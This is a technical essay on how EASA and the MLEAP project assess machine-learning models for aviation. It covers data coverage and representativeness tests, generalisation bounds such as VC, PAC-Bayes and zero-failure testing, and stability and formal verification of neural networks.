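EASA's suggested check that the test data cover all pairs of ODD parameters is too easy to pass to be worth much alone. A team that chooses carefully can cover all 1,500 pair cells with about 120 test points. Such a set might include heavy airplanes at high altitude, heavy airplanes in hot air and hot air at high altitude, but no heavy airplane at high altitude in hot air. An airplane is closest to its performance limit when all three conditions occur together, so a cruise adviser most needs to be right in that case. A team could reasonably require all pairs of parameters, plus all triples among those that are physically linked, such as weight, altitude and temperature.

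The raw count of empty cells overstates the gap in coverage because some combinations are physically impossible. If physical constraints removed 60% of the million cells, the same share as in the collision avoidance study mentioned earlier, 100,000 points would still leave about 78% of the remaining cells empty.

The result also depends on the bins. With three bins per parameter instead of ten, the ODD has only 729 cells and the same points fill them all. Equal bins are not always sensible. In Cappi and colleagues' approach cone, which runs from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, the runway's apparent size more than quadruples across the nearest of ten equal distance bins but grows by only about 11% across the farthest. Ten bins that each cover the same growth, about 44%, would suit a camera better. In general, a bin is narrow enough if the model's task hardly changes inside it, which has to be judged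 from the task because a count of filled cells cannot show it.

A filled cell is also weak evidence by itself, because one correct answer does not show that the model works throughout the cell. Cell coverage also does not account for parameters that the ODD leaves out. If each pair cell has 1,000 independent points and the model makes no errors on the points in a cell, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on its error rate there.

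### The MLEAP project

EASA's learning assurance objectives require evidence of completeness and representativeness but do not name a method for providing it. EASA commissioned the MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) project to find such methods. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the EU. The contractors were LNE (the French national testing laboratory), Airbus Protect (the risk management subsidiary of Airbus) and Numalis (which makes software for checking neural networks). The project's reports express the contractors' views, which do not bind EASA.

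Task 1 dealt with data, while Tasks 2 and 3 dealt with generalisation and with robustness and stability. All three used the same aviation cases:

| Use case | What the model does | Target | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | Transcribes spoken air traffic control instructions | 10% of words wrong, whatever the noise, accent or speed | Airbus and public recordings |
| Visual inspection | Finds dents and lightning strikes in photographs of aircraft | 95% accuracy | 5,225 photographs for dents, 37 for lightning strikes |
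| ACAS Xu | Advises a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft | Reproduce an existing table of advice | 94,404,960 table rows |

For Task 1, the researchers reviewed more than 80 published works and selected about 20 methods for testing. They tried them on small public data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on the aviation cases where a method suited the data. They dropped several methods during testing, and the remaining experiments are often more useful for showing what can go wrong than for showing how to apply a method.

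### Describing gaps as patterns

If a data set has no very heavy airplanes, a count over six parameters finds 100,000 empty cells. An engineer would rather read one line, "no very heavy airplanes", and the graph-based method that MLEAP took from Asudeh and colleagues (2019) produces it.

The method works on patterns, in which each parameter either has a fixed value or can take any value. "Heavy, hot, any altitude" is a pattern, and its parents are the broader patterns "heavy" and "hot". The team chooses a threshold, and the program searches for maximal uncovered patterns, which have fewer data points than the threshold although all their parents have enough. Six parameters with ten bins each give 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, patterns, which are all the cells in the table above plus the single bins and the whole set. The search can skip most of them because every narrower version of an uncovered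 pattern is also uncovered.

The gaps the program reports depend on the threshold. Of the 891 Titanic passengers, 577 were men, 342 survived, and 109 of the survivors were men. With a threshold of 223, a quarter of the passengers, "male survivor" is a maximal uncovered pattern, because men and survivors each meet the threshold but male survivors do not. With a threshold of 446, survivors as a whole fall short, so the program reports that broader gap instead. The researchers had to compare runs with different thresholds by hand, which they called a limit on the method's practical use.

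The method gave its clearest result on the air traffic control recordings, which were labelled with the speaker's gender, role and accent. The rarest pairs were women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents. The shortage of Chinese-accented women is directly relevant because the system was required to work with French and Chinese accents. The researchers recommended testing the model separately on such groups. This seems the right use of the method, since it identifies underrepresented groups and testing can then show whether the gaps affect performance.

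Patterns require named parameters that have few values or are grouped into bins. The inspection photographs came with few such descriptions, so the researchers could not apply the method to them. With some extra work, a team building a runway detector could record distance, sun elevation, weather and surface for each image. Doing this for the twenty or more visual features that experts might list is much harder, because twenty yes-or-no features already produce about 3.5 billion patterns.

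### Comparing a data set with operation

Checking cells and patterns tests whether a data set is complete. To test whether it is representative, a team needs to compare it with other data, usually a sample of records from service.

For one numerical parameter, such as weight, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every weight w, the analyst calculates the share of flights below w in the data set, F₁(w), and in service, F₂(w). The test statistic is the largest difference between the two:

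D = max |F₁(w) − F₂(w)|

If both samples contain n flights, the analyst rejects the hypothesis that they come from the same distribution, at the usual 5% level, when the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This limit is 0.019 for 10,000 flights and 0.19 for 100, so a difference of 2 percentage points fails with the larger samples while a difference of 19 points passes with the smaller ones. A team can therefore pass most easily by collecting very little data. A requirement should instead specify the largest acceptable difference and enough data to rule out anything larger.

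The chi-square test does the same job for categories. The analyst compares the observed count O in each category with the count E that service would produce, and adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose that 60% of approaches take place in clear daylight, 30% under cloud, 9% at dusk and 1% in fog, and that a set of 200 images contains 120, 61, 19 and 0 of these. The chi-squared statistic is 2.1, well below the limit of 7.8 for four categories, so the set passes even though it contains no images of fog. With 1,000 images in nearly the same proportions (600, 305, 95 and 0), the statistic is 10.4 and the set fails. Statisticians usually want an expected count of at least five in each category, and the set of 200 is too small to meet this for fog, where the expected count is two. A reviewer should therefore check the expected counts before accepting a pass.

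Testing each parameter separately can also hide a large gap. Suppose half of all flights are heavy, half are in hot air, and the two are unrelated. A data set split evenly between light airplanes in hot air and heavy airplanes in cold air matches both distributions but contains no heavy airplanes in hot air. The pair count would reveal this gap, so the tests should be used together.

In 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of neural networks for aircraft, proposed a distribution discriminator, a function that tests whether data come from the distribution expected in operation. It does not need separate parameters. One way to build such a function is to train a classifier on equal numbers of images from the data set and from service to identify the source of each image, then test it on images it has not seen. If it does no better than guessing, the test has detected no difference between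 the two sources.

If the classifier correctly identifies the source of a fraction a of the images, there must be some kind of image whose frequency differs between the two sources by at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 60% therefore proves a difference of at least 20 percentage points, possibly in a combination of features that nobody listed.

A classifier's failure to tell service images from the data set does not show that the two match, and this is the tool's main weakness for safety work. If 1% of service images show fog and the data set has none, a classifier that recognises all fog will still be right only 50.5% of the time. It would take tens of thousands of images to tell this from guessing. A weak classifier may also miss a large difference, and a strong one may detect a harmless difference, such as the way one camera compresses its files. The team would then have to look at the images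 that the classifier could identify and decide whether the difference matters.

All of these comparisons need operational records, which do not exist for a new camera on a new aircraft. A team can use test flights instead, but pilots and managers choose where and when to fly them, usually in good weather. If the data set matches the test flights, the reason may only be that the same people planned both.

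### Measures for images and sound

An image has far too many pixels for developers to check a data set by dividing the input space into cells or testing one parameter at a time. Instead, they either describe each image by a few recorded parameters or calculate measures from the image itself. Cappi and colleagues describe each image by six geometric parameters. MLEAP tried several measures calculated from the images themselves, mostly on the inspection photographs.

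Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most, and the analyst plots every point along the first two. Ideally the points form an even cloud, and empty areas are a sign of missing data. However, a gap in six-dimensional data can be hidden in the two-dimensional plot because other points cover it.

The researchers tried this first on ACAS Xu, expecting an even cloud because the table should be complete, but they found regular vertical lines with gaps between them. They could explain the lines after another experiment led them to check how many values each parameter takes. The time until the aircraft lose vertical separation has 10 values, each aircraft's speed 12, the distance between them 39, and two angles 41 each. The product is 94,404,960, exactly the number of rows. The table is a grid that contains every combination once, and the lines are probably its 39 distances.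 The first direction held practically all the variation, as one would expect if nobody had scaled the data, because the distances have a standard deviation of about 45,000 feet and the speeds one of less than 400 feet per second.

The photographs gave a more doubtful result. There were only 37 for lightning strikes, so developers had added 20 altered copies of each marked strike. The original strikes formed a thin, scattered cloud when plotted, and the copies made it much denser because their points lay near the old ones. The researchers took this as a sign of better completeness, which is hard to accept because altered copies add no strikes on other parts of the aircraft and no new kinds of damage.

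**Entropy.** Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set is spread over its categories:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of category i. The inspection data contained 1,485 dents of one class and 249 of another, which gives an entropy of 0.59, where an even split would give 1. The measure is quick and useful for finding imbalance, but it doesn't account for how often each category occurs in service. A data set with fog in its true proportion of 1% scores 0.08, while an unrepresentative one with 50% fog scores the maximum of 1.

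The researchers also calculated the entropy of the pixels within each photograph. It averaged about 7 and peaked at about 8. They compared these values with the logarithm of the number of pixels, about 20 to 24, and concluded that the photographs were simple. But if brightness has 256 levels, as in ordinary photographs, pixel entropy cannot exceed log₂ 256 = 8, however large the image is. The observed maximum suggests that this limit applied, in which case the photographs were nearly as varied as possible by this measure. Either way, the measure would be of little help, because shuffling a photograph's pixels does not change its entropy.

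**Neuron coverage.** Every input exercises every neuron, so developers can instead count the neurons whose output exceeds a threshold. Two data sets that activate a network in the same way may be similar for that network. On handwritten digits, the validation and test images gave nearly identical curves of coverage against threshold. Between thresholds of about 0.3 and 0.5, misclassified digits activated more neurons than average, so unusual activation might help identify difficult inputs.

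For lightning strikes, the researchers took similar curves as a hint that the data sets represented one another well. This is very weak evidence, because the validation set held only six photographs and the test set three. Even if a model handled all three test photographs correctly, its true failure rate could still be 60%.

The three measures also gave conflicting results for the altered copies. In the plot, the copies appeared to make the lightning data more complete. Based on entropy, the researchers judged the increase for one class too large to be beneficial. The trends in neuron coverage did not change, so they inferred that the model had not learned from the copies. New photographs of real strikes would have settled the question, which no calculation from the existing 37 could do.

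**Similarity between samples.** A network can convert an image or recording into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. The analyst can then check whether each input from service has a neighbour in the data set within a chosen distance. If 970 of 1,000 service images have one, coverage is 97%, and an engineer can inspect the other 30 to see what is missing. This is probably the most practical image measure for a team that has service data, but it misses any differences the embedding ignores. For example, an embedding that ignores weather will place a foggy runway next to a clear one, so the foggy image will count as covered even if the data set contains no fog.

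The MLEAP researchers also tested the method on speech, with poor results. They compared a set of three spoken commands with an exact copy of itself. The similarity score should have been 100%, but it was 85%, then 88%, then 66%, apparently because the software produced slightly different embeddings each time. They then tried other embeddings and compared commands with the same meaning but different words, such as "Fetch my shoes" and "Go get me my shoes". The average score was 86%, 66% or 52%, depending on the embedding, and further tests suggested that none of the embeddings captured meaning. Comparing two sets of three recordings took ten minutes on a laptop. The researchers did not use the method on the aviation cases.

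Cleanlab, a program that looks for faulty data, flagged 2,602 outliers, 722 near-duplicates and 120 suspected label errors among 60,000 handwritten digits. With a 97% accurate network, many of the flagged images were unusual. With a 75% accurate network, the outliers were mostly clear digits that the network handled poorly. Such a tool needs a nearly finished model, and by then new data are expensive. In the dent photographs used for training, Cleanlab usefully identified 7.7% as blurred and 3.9% as near-duplicates. Its three suspected label errors in the inspection data were all false alarms.

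### Why assessment stays case by case

Galibert and colleagues conclude that all the methods "remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and need rigorous expert analysis. No tested tool measured completeness or representativeness directly, and a method that suited photographs often failed on speech or tables. According to the final report, finding a general way to assess any data set against the real conditions it should capture remains an open challenge. The difficulty is partly one of principle, because measuring either property objectively requires knowing the full extent and distribution of what happens in service, which is what teams collect data to learn.

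The project therefore recommends starting with simple checks, such as the range and number of values of each parameter, which would have explained the ACAS Xu plot at the outset. It also recommends deriving data requirements from the ODD before collecting data, and later using the trained model to find weak spots. When data are missing, a team can narrow the ODD. LNE's set of field photographs covered four of the 48 plant families on a list of European weeds, which is far too few for a general weed detector but may be enough for a machine that removes only those four.

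One Task 1 experiment shows why expert judgement is necessary and how it can go wrong. The researchers applied a checklist from the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, that asks developers to compare a data set with the population in service and to assess whether it sufficiently represents the relevant groups. The checklist gives little indication of what result is acceptable, so the researchers rewrote the two steps as pass/fail criteria. Their criteria still contain the words "reasonably" and "sufficiently", which they left experts in each field to define. For ACAS Xu, they divided the distance between the aircraft into risk classes. They described these classes as arbitrary and said air traffic experts should define them in a real project.

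| Risk class | Distance | Table rows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Up to 500 feet | 2,420,640 | 2.56% |
| High | 501 to 1,000 feet | 2,420,640 | 2.56% |
| Average | 1,001 to 2,000 feet | 0 | 0% |
| Safe | Above 2,000 feet | 89,563,680 | 94.87% |

The researchers thought it unlikely that the table had such a bias and blamed their own classes. They were probably right about the classes, since 2,000 feet is not a safe distance between two fast aircraft on converging paths. But the table does have a gap. Each of the 39 distances accounts for 2,420,640 rows, so the table has one distance up to 500 feet, one between 501 and 1,000, none between 1,001 and 2,000, and 37 above that. A network can reproduce every row without anyone having checked its advice in that gap. An expert in collision avoidance would know how the original system handles distances between its rows, and therefore what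 the network should do there.

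## Generalisation: what test results say about performance in service

Even a complete and representative data set is only a sample of the conditions in which a model will operate. A runway detector might find every runway in 10,000 test images and then be used on millions of approaches that nobody has filmed. EASA wants applicants to state how much worse a model could perform on such unseen cases. Under Objective LM-04, they should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", and under LM-14 they should check those bounds against the test set.

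### The gap and the guarantee

The in-sample error, E_in, is the model's average error on its training data. The out-of-sample error, E_out, is its expected error in operation, which nobody can measure in advance. The generalisation gap is the distance between them:

G = |E_out − E_in|

If a detector misses 1% of the runways in its training images and would miss 3% in service, the gap is 2 percentage points. EASA's Concept Paper describes a guarantee of this form:

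P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the team will tolerate, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The probability concerns the draw of the training data, not individual flights. Suppose 100 teams each train the same kind of model on their own random training set of the same size, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. At most about five teams should end up with a gap of 1 percentage point or more, but no team can tell from the formula whether it is one of them.

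This approach goes back to a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, whose first report appeared in 2020. EASA called the report a first major step in defining learning assurance, but acknowledged that it relied on assumptions and a specific use case. The report defines bias and variance in terms of an average model, obtained by training the same kind of model on every possible data set of a given size and averaging the outputs. Bias measures how far this average model is from the correct function, and variance measures how far the individual models scatter around the average. High variance tends to produce a large gap.

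The Concept Paper's suggested check for LM-08 does not measure bias and variance in this sense. It takes the mean of the in-sample error as the bias and its statistical variance as the variance. A network that memorises every training image has an in-sample error of zero however often the team retrains it, so it would score perfectly on both measures and could still be useless on new images. The methods suggested for LM-07 are better. In k-fold sampling, for example, the team divides the data into k parts and trains k times, leaving out a different part each time and testing on it.

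### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound

In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed how to limit the gap without knowing anything about the distribution of the data. The Concept Paper prints this version of their bound:

G < √( [d × log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)] / N )

N is the number of training examples, δ is the failure probability introduced above, log is the natural logarithm, and d is the VC dimension of the model family. The model family is the set of all functions that the chosen architecture can compute with some setting of its weights, and its VC dimension is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way.

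A rule that calls an airplane "too heavy" above some weight t has a VC dimension of 1. We can choose t to give any single airplane either label, but no t makes the lighter of two airplanes "too heavy" and the heavier one acceptable. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of trainable weights, so one of a million is plausible for a small image network.

With d = 1,000,000, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is

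√( [10⁶ × log 2 + log 20] / 10⁶ ) ≈ √0.693 ≈ 0.83

A detector that finds every runway in its training images could therefore miss up to 83% in service. More data help slowly:

| Training examples | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.83 |
| 10 million | 0.55 |
| 100 million | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.09 |
| 124 billion | 0.01 |

The value of δ has little effect on the bound. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a billion adds about 18 to a numerator of 693,000. Many textbooks use a version that adds 1 to the logarithm that d multiplies, which gives a bound of 1.30 for a million examples. This is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

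The bound is loose because it must hold for every model in the family and every distribution of data. If the VC dimension equals the number of examples, the family may be able to fit any labels, including ones assigned by coin toss. A network that learned such labels would score perfectly in training and be right half the time on new examples. The formula contains only d, N and δ, so it gives the same value for this network as for one of the same design trained on correct labels.

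EASA concluded from the 2020 project that, for large networks, such bounds are usually too high to be useful unless the team has an impractical amount of training data. EASA does not rule out that applicants might soon rely on tighter bounds.

### Compression and PAC-Bayes

Compression bounds rely on the fact that a trained network is often simpler than its size suggests. If a much smaller network gives nearly the same answers, the team can use the smaller network's complexity in the bound. In the example above, reducing d from a million to 10,000 lowers the bound from 0.83 to 0.23. The guarantee then applies to the smaller network, so the team has to account for any difference between its answers and those of the original.

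PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") measure how far training moved the weights. The team fixes a probability distribution π over the weights before it sees the data. After training, it describes the result by a second distribution ρ, for example one centred on the trained weights. In a version by David McAllester, the expected error exceeds the training error by at most

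√( [KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) + (5/2) log N + 8] / (2N − 1) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(ρ‖π), measures how much ρ differs from π. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.018 even if training changed nothing, and it reaches 0.1 when the divergence is about 1,160. A large network can therefore have a tight bound if training barely changed its weights. However, the guarantee covers the average error of networks with weights drawn at random from ρ, whereas the aircraft carries a single network with fixed weights.

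### What MLEAP found

Task 2 of the MLEAP project tried such bounds. According to the final report published by EASA, the researchers selected 13. They first applied those they could calculate to Fashion-MNIST, a public set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained six networks with 0.57 to 22.5 million parameters.

The bounds were upper limits on the gap in cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct class. A model that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.3. The measured gap between training and test loss was at most 0.4. Before training, the bounds ranged from 1.8 to 62,218. After training, when the researchers could use the trained weights in some of the formulas, the lowest bound was 1.2.

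Cutting the network to 424,810 parameters lowered one PAC-Bayes bound, Catoni's, from 14.4 to 0.8, but it also made the network worse. Test loss rose from 0.23 to 0.29, and accuracy fell from 91% to 89%. Added to a training loss of about 0.2, the bound means that the true loss is below 1 with 95% probability. This does not limit the number of wrong answers, because a model that always gives the correct class a probability of 37% and some wrong class 40% has a loss just under 1 and is wrong every time.

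The aviation models show how strongly the bounds depend on size. These are the PAC-Bayes bounds after training:

| Model | Parameters | Cantoni | McAllester | Tolstikhin and Seldin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | About 13,000 | 0.014 | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| Clothing, reduced network | 424,810 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Clothing, six original networks | 0.57 to 22.5 million | 9.8 to 66.8 | 1.2 to 4.9 | 3 to 48.6 |
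| Dent detection | About 7 million | 52 | 15 | 468 |
| Speech to text | About 310 million | 2,255 | 90 | 16,425 |

The models use different losses, so only the broad pattern is meaningful. The researchers could calculate results for the dent and speech networks only by approximating them with simpler ones. They estimated that tight bounds for such networks would need more than a billion training examples.

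The compression results are inconclusive. For each of the six clothing networks, the compression bound, which was between 3 and 21, was the same before and after training. The researchers probably kept their initial assumption about how compressible a network is instead of measuring it.

The tight bounds for ACAS Xu are of limited use because a small average error does not guarantee the right advice. The network estimates a cost for each possible piece of advice, and the system picks the one with the lowest cost. If the two lowest costs differ by 1%, errors of just over half a percent in opposite directions can reverse the choice. A bound for rows drawn at random from the table also does not cover advice for situations that fall between rows.

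The experiments also exposed a weakness in EASA's pair of objectives. A team can satisfy LM-04 with a bound of 15, and any sensible test result will then satisfy LM-14. The MLEAP researchers noticed this. Their speech models complied with the bounds, including one that failed badly on recordings from elsewhere, as described below.

### Bounds from the test set alone

In the meantime, EASA suggests obtaining generalisation bounds during testing. These bounds do not depend on the model's complexity, such as its number of weights, because the model is fixed before it is run on the test data.

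Suppose the true failure rate is p. The probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this probability is below 5%. For small p, the limit is

p ≈ log(20) / n ≈ 3/n

To show what this requires, the last column of the table assumes 400 flights a week and one recorded approach per flight. Xwing, the autonomous flight company where the Durand and colleagues paper's lead authors worked, had a cargo airline that flew about that many flights a week with 35 small airplanes.

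| Failure rate to demonstrate | Trials without a failure | Time at 400 approaches a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 7.5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 14 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 144,000 years |

Testing can therefore support a failure rate of 10⁻³, and with a large fleet perhaps 10⁻⁵, but not 10⁻⁹. A surrogate model is an exception, because the algorithm it replaces supplies the correct answers. A cluster running a thousand cases a second could compare the cruise adviser with the original algorithm on three billion cases in 35 days.

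A test of exactly 3,000 trials allows no failures, so a detector that meets the limit may still not pass. If its true failure rate is half the limit, its chance of passing is only 22%, and even at a tenth of the limit it is 74%. With one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 4.7/n, and with two to 6.3/n. A good model is therefore more likely to pass a longer test that allows a few failures. In 10,000 trials, the team can accept up to four failures and still demonstrate 10⁻³, and a detector at a tenth of the limit would pass 99.6% of the time. The team has to set the number of trials and the number of allowed failures before the test.

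When failures are common, a team can use the Chernoff bound, which the MLEAP report recommends. The test error differs from the true error by at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, if

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For the reduced clothing network, 10,000 test images give ε = 0.014 at 95% confidence. At that confidence, its accuracy on new pictures from the same source is at least 87.6%, whereas the bound from training could not exclude 0%. But halving ε takes four times as many examples. The report calculates that ε = 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence requires 265 million. If the model makes no errors in the test, the zero-failure rule requires only about 46,000 for the same limit and confidence. The report also says that ε = 0.01 with 90% confidence requires nearly 50,000 examples, but its own formula gives about 15,000.

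Durand and colleagues use a simulator to reduce the number of trials. Their algorithm selects simulated approaches, fits a map of where the detector fails, and weights the map by how often each kind of approach occurs. In a demonstration that they deliberately stopped after 33 iterations, it estimated a failure rate of 5.8 × 10⁻³ against a requirement of 10⁻⁴. The reduction in trials depends on the assumption that failures form regions on the map, whose axes the team chose. Here the axes are distance and glide slope, so the map would not show failures caused by fresh tar on the runway.

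### How the premises fail in flight data

All these limits assume that the trials are independent, that nobody has used the test set to shape the model, and that the test data come from the same distribution as the data the model will receive in operation.

**Independence.** Durand and colleagues' 3,488 test images come from only nine flights. If a detector missed none of the runways, a team that treated the images as independent would claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.09%. But haze or a dirty lens can spoil a whole flight. If failures affect whole flights, the team has only nine trials, and solving (1 − p)⁹ = 0.05 gives a limit of 28%. The actual limit is somewhere between these figures. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier for images from one approach, the images are equivalent to about 18 independent ones and the limit is 15%. Durand and colleagues keep each landing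 sequence in a single set, which prevents leakage from the training data but does not make the test images independent of each other.

If a team compares k finished models on the same untouched test set of n examples, the upper limit on the failure rate of a model without failures rises from log(20)/n to log(20k)/n. That is 6/n for 20 models, twice the limit for one model, and only 9.9/n for 1,000. EASA refers applicants to work on such bounds by the computer scientist Kenji Kawaguchi. The MLEAP researchers rejected Kawaguchi's bound as useless because a network family contains infinitely many functions. This looks like a misreading, because the bound counts models that are independent of the held-out data, so a team with 20 finished networks can count 20. With 10,000 held-out examples, the formula in the report then limits the gap between the test and true error rates to about 1.8 percentage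 points at 95% confidence.

The calculation is no longer valid once the test results influence the next model. Durand and colleagues would let the certification team describe the general features of the failures to developers, but not share the images. This slows the loss of independence described earlier but does not prevent it.

MLEAP's speech experiments show how badly the assumption that test data and service data come from the same distribution can fail. Airbus had trained a model on air traffic control recordings from French airports. The target was a word error rate of 10%, measured as the number of substituted, missing and inserted words as a share of the transcript. The researchers also tested two open-source models, already trained on public air traffic control recordings, before and after further training on the Airbus recordings. The second test set, ATCO2, contains recordings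 with Czech, Slovak, German, French and Australian accents.

| Model | Word errors, Airbus data | Word errors, ATCO2 data |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus model | 11.43% | 91.05% |
| Open-source model 1, original | 43.70% | 45.54% |
| Open-source model 1, after further training | 15.13% | 28.75% |
| Open-source model 2, original | 34.63% | 36.27% |
| Open-source model 2, after further training | 14.76% | 29.85% |

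The researchers attribute the Airbus model's sharp drop in accuracy to unfamiliar accents, different recording equipment, and names of airports and airlines that were absent from its training data. Its 11.43% may be a fair estimate for French airports. A larger test set from the same source would have made that estimate more precise but would not have revealed the 91%.

Training data can also drift away from the data seen in operation. In one experiment, researchers enlarged a set of clothing images with slightly rotated and shifted copies. The test loss fell until the set had 100,000 images, 40,000 of them copies, and then rose as the copies came to outnumber the originals.

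The premise that tests represent service conditions is hardest to defend for very low failure rates. If one approach in 1,000 involves a condition missing from the tests, and the detector always fails there, its failure rate is at least 10⁻³ however many trials it has passed. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ from testing alone, a team would need to know that fewer than one approach in 100,000 falls outside the tested conditions. With 10,000 flights in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects only differences of about 2 percentage points or more.

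The MLEAP researchers suggest supplementing the bounds with error analysis, simulation and conformal prediction, though they examined conformal prediction only briefly. In this method, the model returns a set of possible answers, and the team uses separate calibration data to make the sets large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The method works for any distribution, but the calibration data and operations must share the same distribution. The rate is also an average, so if 1% of approaches take place in fog, a detector can reach 95% overall when its sets contain the right answer in 96% of clear-air approaches and in none of the foggy ones.

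## Stability, robustness and unintended behaviour

A generalisation bound concerns average error, but a detector with a low average error may still find a runway in one video frame and lose it in the next because a few pixels changed. EASA therefore asks applicants, under Objectives LM-11 to LM-13, to assess how much the outcome of training depends on chance, how the trained model reacts to ordinary noise, and how it performs in adverse conditions.

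### Four properties that are easy to confuse

For a runway detector, the properties differ in what changes:

| Property | What changes | Example | EASA objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm | The training data or settings | The team retrains without 1% of the images, and the new detector misses runways with worn markings | LM-11 |
| Stability of the trained model | The input, by a normal amount | Sensor noise alters each pixel slightly, and the box around the runway jumps sideways | LM-12 |
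| Robustness | The conditions, which become adverse but stay inside the ODD | Fog lowers the contrast | LM-13 |
| Behaviour outside the ODD | The input no longer belongs to the domain | The camera films a highway, and the detector reports a runway | LM-13 |

For LM-11, EASA expects the team to examine the effects of replacing training examples, adding noise to them or mislabelling some. Random starting weights, the optimisation method and the training settings can also cause instability. If two training runs on nearly the same data produce very different detectors, the behaviour of the approved one depends partly on chance.

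For LM-12, the test cases must cover the whole ODD, including its edge and corner cases and any singular points, where a function is undefined or badly behaved. The disturbances must also be realistic for the ODD. If an airspeed sensor is normally wrong by up to 2 knots, a test with errors of 0.1 knots is of little use.

For LM-13, the team tests conditions such as snow and fog, then adds inputs from outside the domain and adversarial inputs. Adversarial inputs are ones that someone has found, often with an optimisation program, to disrupt the model's output, and they don't come from any requirement. EASA suggests adding them to the training data and retraining, but this produces a new model, so the team has to search for adversarial inputs again.

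Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a detector that never reports a runway is perfectly stable. But a model that chooses between actions cannot be stable everywhere. If a collision adviser recommends climbing in some situations and descending in others, its advice has to change somewhere in between, and near that point even very slight noise can change it. A good stability requirement specifies what behaviour is acceptable near such boundaries.

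The ISO/IEC standards tend to use "robustness" for both stability and robustness, so an applicant who cites them should say which one a test addresses. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* matches LM-12 and LM-13 to SU-LM-12 and SU-LM-13 in the proposed Issue 03, on which EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August.

### Bounding a network's output over a region

Testing can try only some of the noisy versions of an image. If each pixel in a grey patch of 50 by 50 pixels may be one step darker, unchanged or one step brighter, the patch has 3²⁵⁰⁰ versions, a number with 1,193 digits. Formal verification instead uses a calculation that covers every version.

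A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how this works. Suppose the sensors read x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, and each reading may be wrong by up to 0.1. The network computes

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = a − b

and advises a climb if y is above 0.5. The readings themselves give a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and y = 1.0, so the advice is to climb. To check every other reading the noise allows, we calculate with ranges instead of numbers:

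1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. a is at least 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and at most 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7.
3. b is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.
4. y is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

The output never falls below 0.6, so the network advises a climb for every reading in the region. Proving this for infinitely many readings takes only a few additions.

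The bounds are correct but too wide. Both neurons are active throughout the region, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Step 4 combined the smallest a, which needs x₁ = 0.9, with the largest b, which needs x₁ = 1.1, but x₁ cannot have both values at once. If the threshold for a climb were 0.65, the property would still be true, but the calculation would not prove it.

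One remedy is to split the region. Treating x₁ from 0.9 to 1.0 and from 1.0 to 1.1 separately gives a lower bound of 0.7 for each half, which is enough. Another remedy is to track how a and b depend on the inputs. More elaborate shapes than boxes, such as zonotopes and polyhedra, keep some of this information but need more computation. Tools that use these shapes can handle large networks but sometimes fail to reach an answer. Exact solvers instead turn every neuron into a constraint and search for an input that violates the property. For max(0, ·) neurons, they can in principle always settle the question, but each neuron may be on or off, so the number of cases can double with every neuron added.

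EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations, meaning regions around particular inputs. The example suggests that this is because the right answer changes over a large region. If the readings could be wrong by 1 instead of 0.1, the true value of y could fall to −1, and the claim "always climb" would be false. A proof over a large region would need a formula for the right answer everywhere in it, which nobody has for runway images. A team can therefore require only that the answer stay the same near a labelled image.

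Splitting the input space into boxes does not solve this for images either. Dividing each of two inputs into ten slices gives 100 boxes, but doing the same for 1,000 pixels gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A proof of stability around 10,000 test images therefore does not cover the images between them.

### What MLEAP found

Task 3 of the MLEAP project applied LM-11 to LM-13 to public examples and to the aviation cases. Its main tools for formal analysis included ERAN, an academic program, and Saimple, a commercial product of the contractor Numalis. The final report, published by EASA, gives the clearest figures for a small network that decides whether a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels from the Rosetta space mission shows a crater. The researchers counted the images for which they could prove that the answer would not change:

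| Permitted change | Images proved stable |
|---|---|
| Every pixel, by 1 brightness step of 255 (zonotopes) | 86% |
| Every pixel, by 1 step (polytopes, which are more precise) | 92% |
| Every pixel, by 2 steps (zonotopes) | 5% |
| Every pixel, by 2 steps (polytopes) | 12% |
| Pixels in a halo from stray light, by up to 10 steps | 33% |
| Pixels on a streak left by gamma radiation, to any value | 50% |

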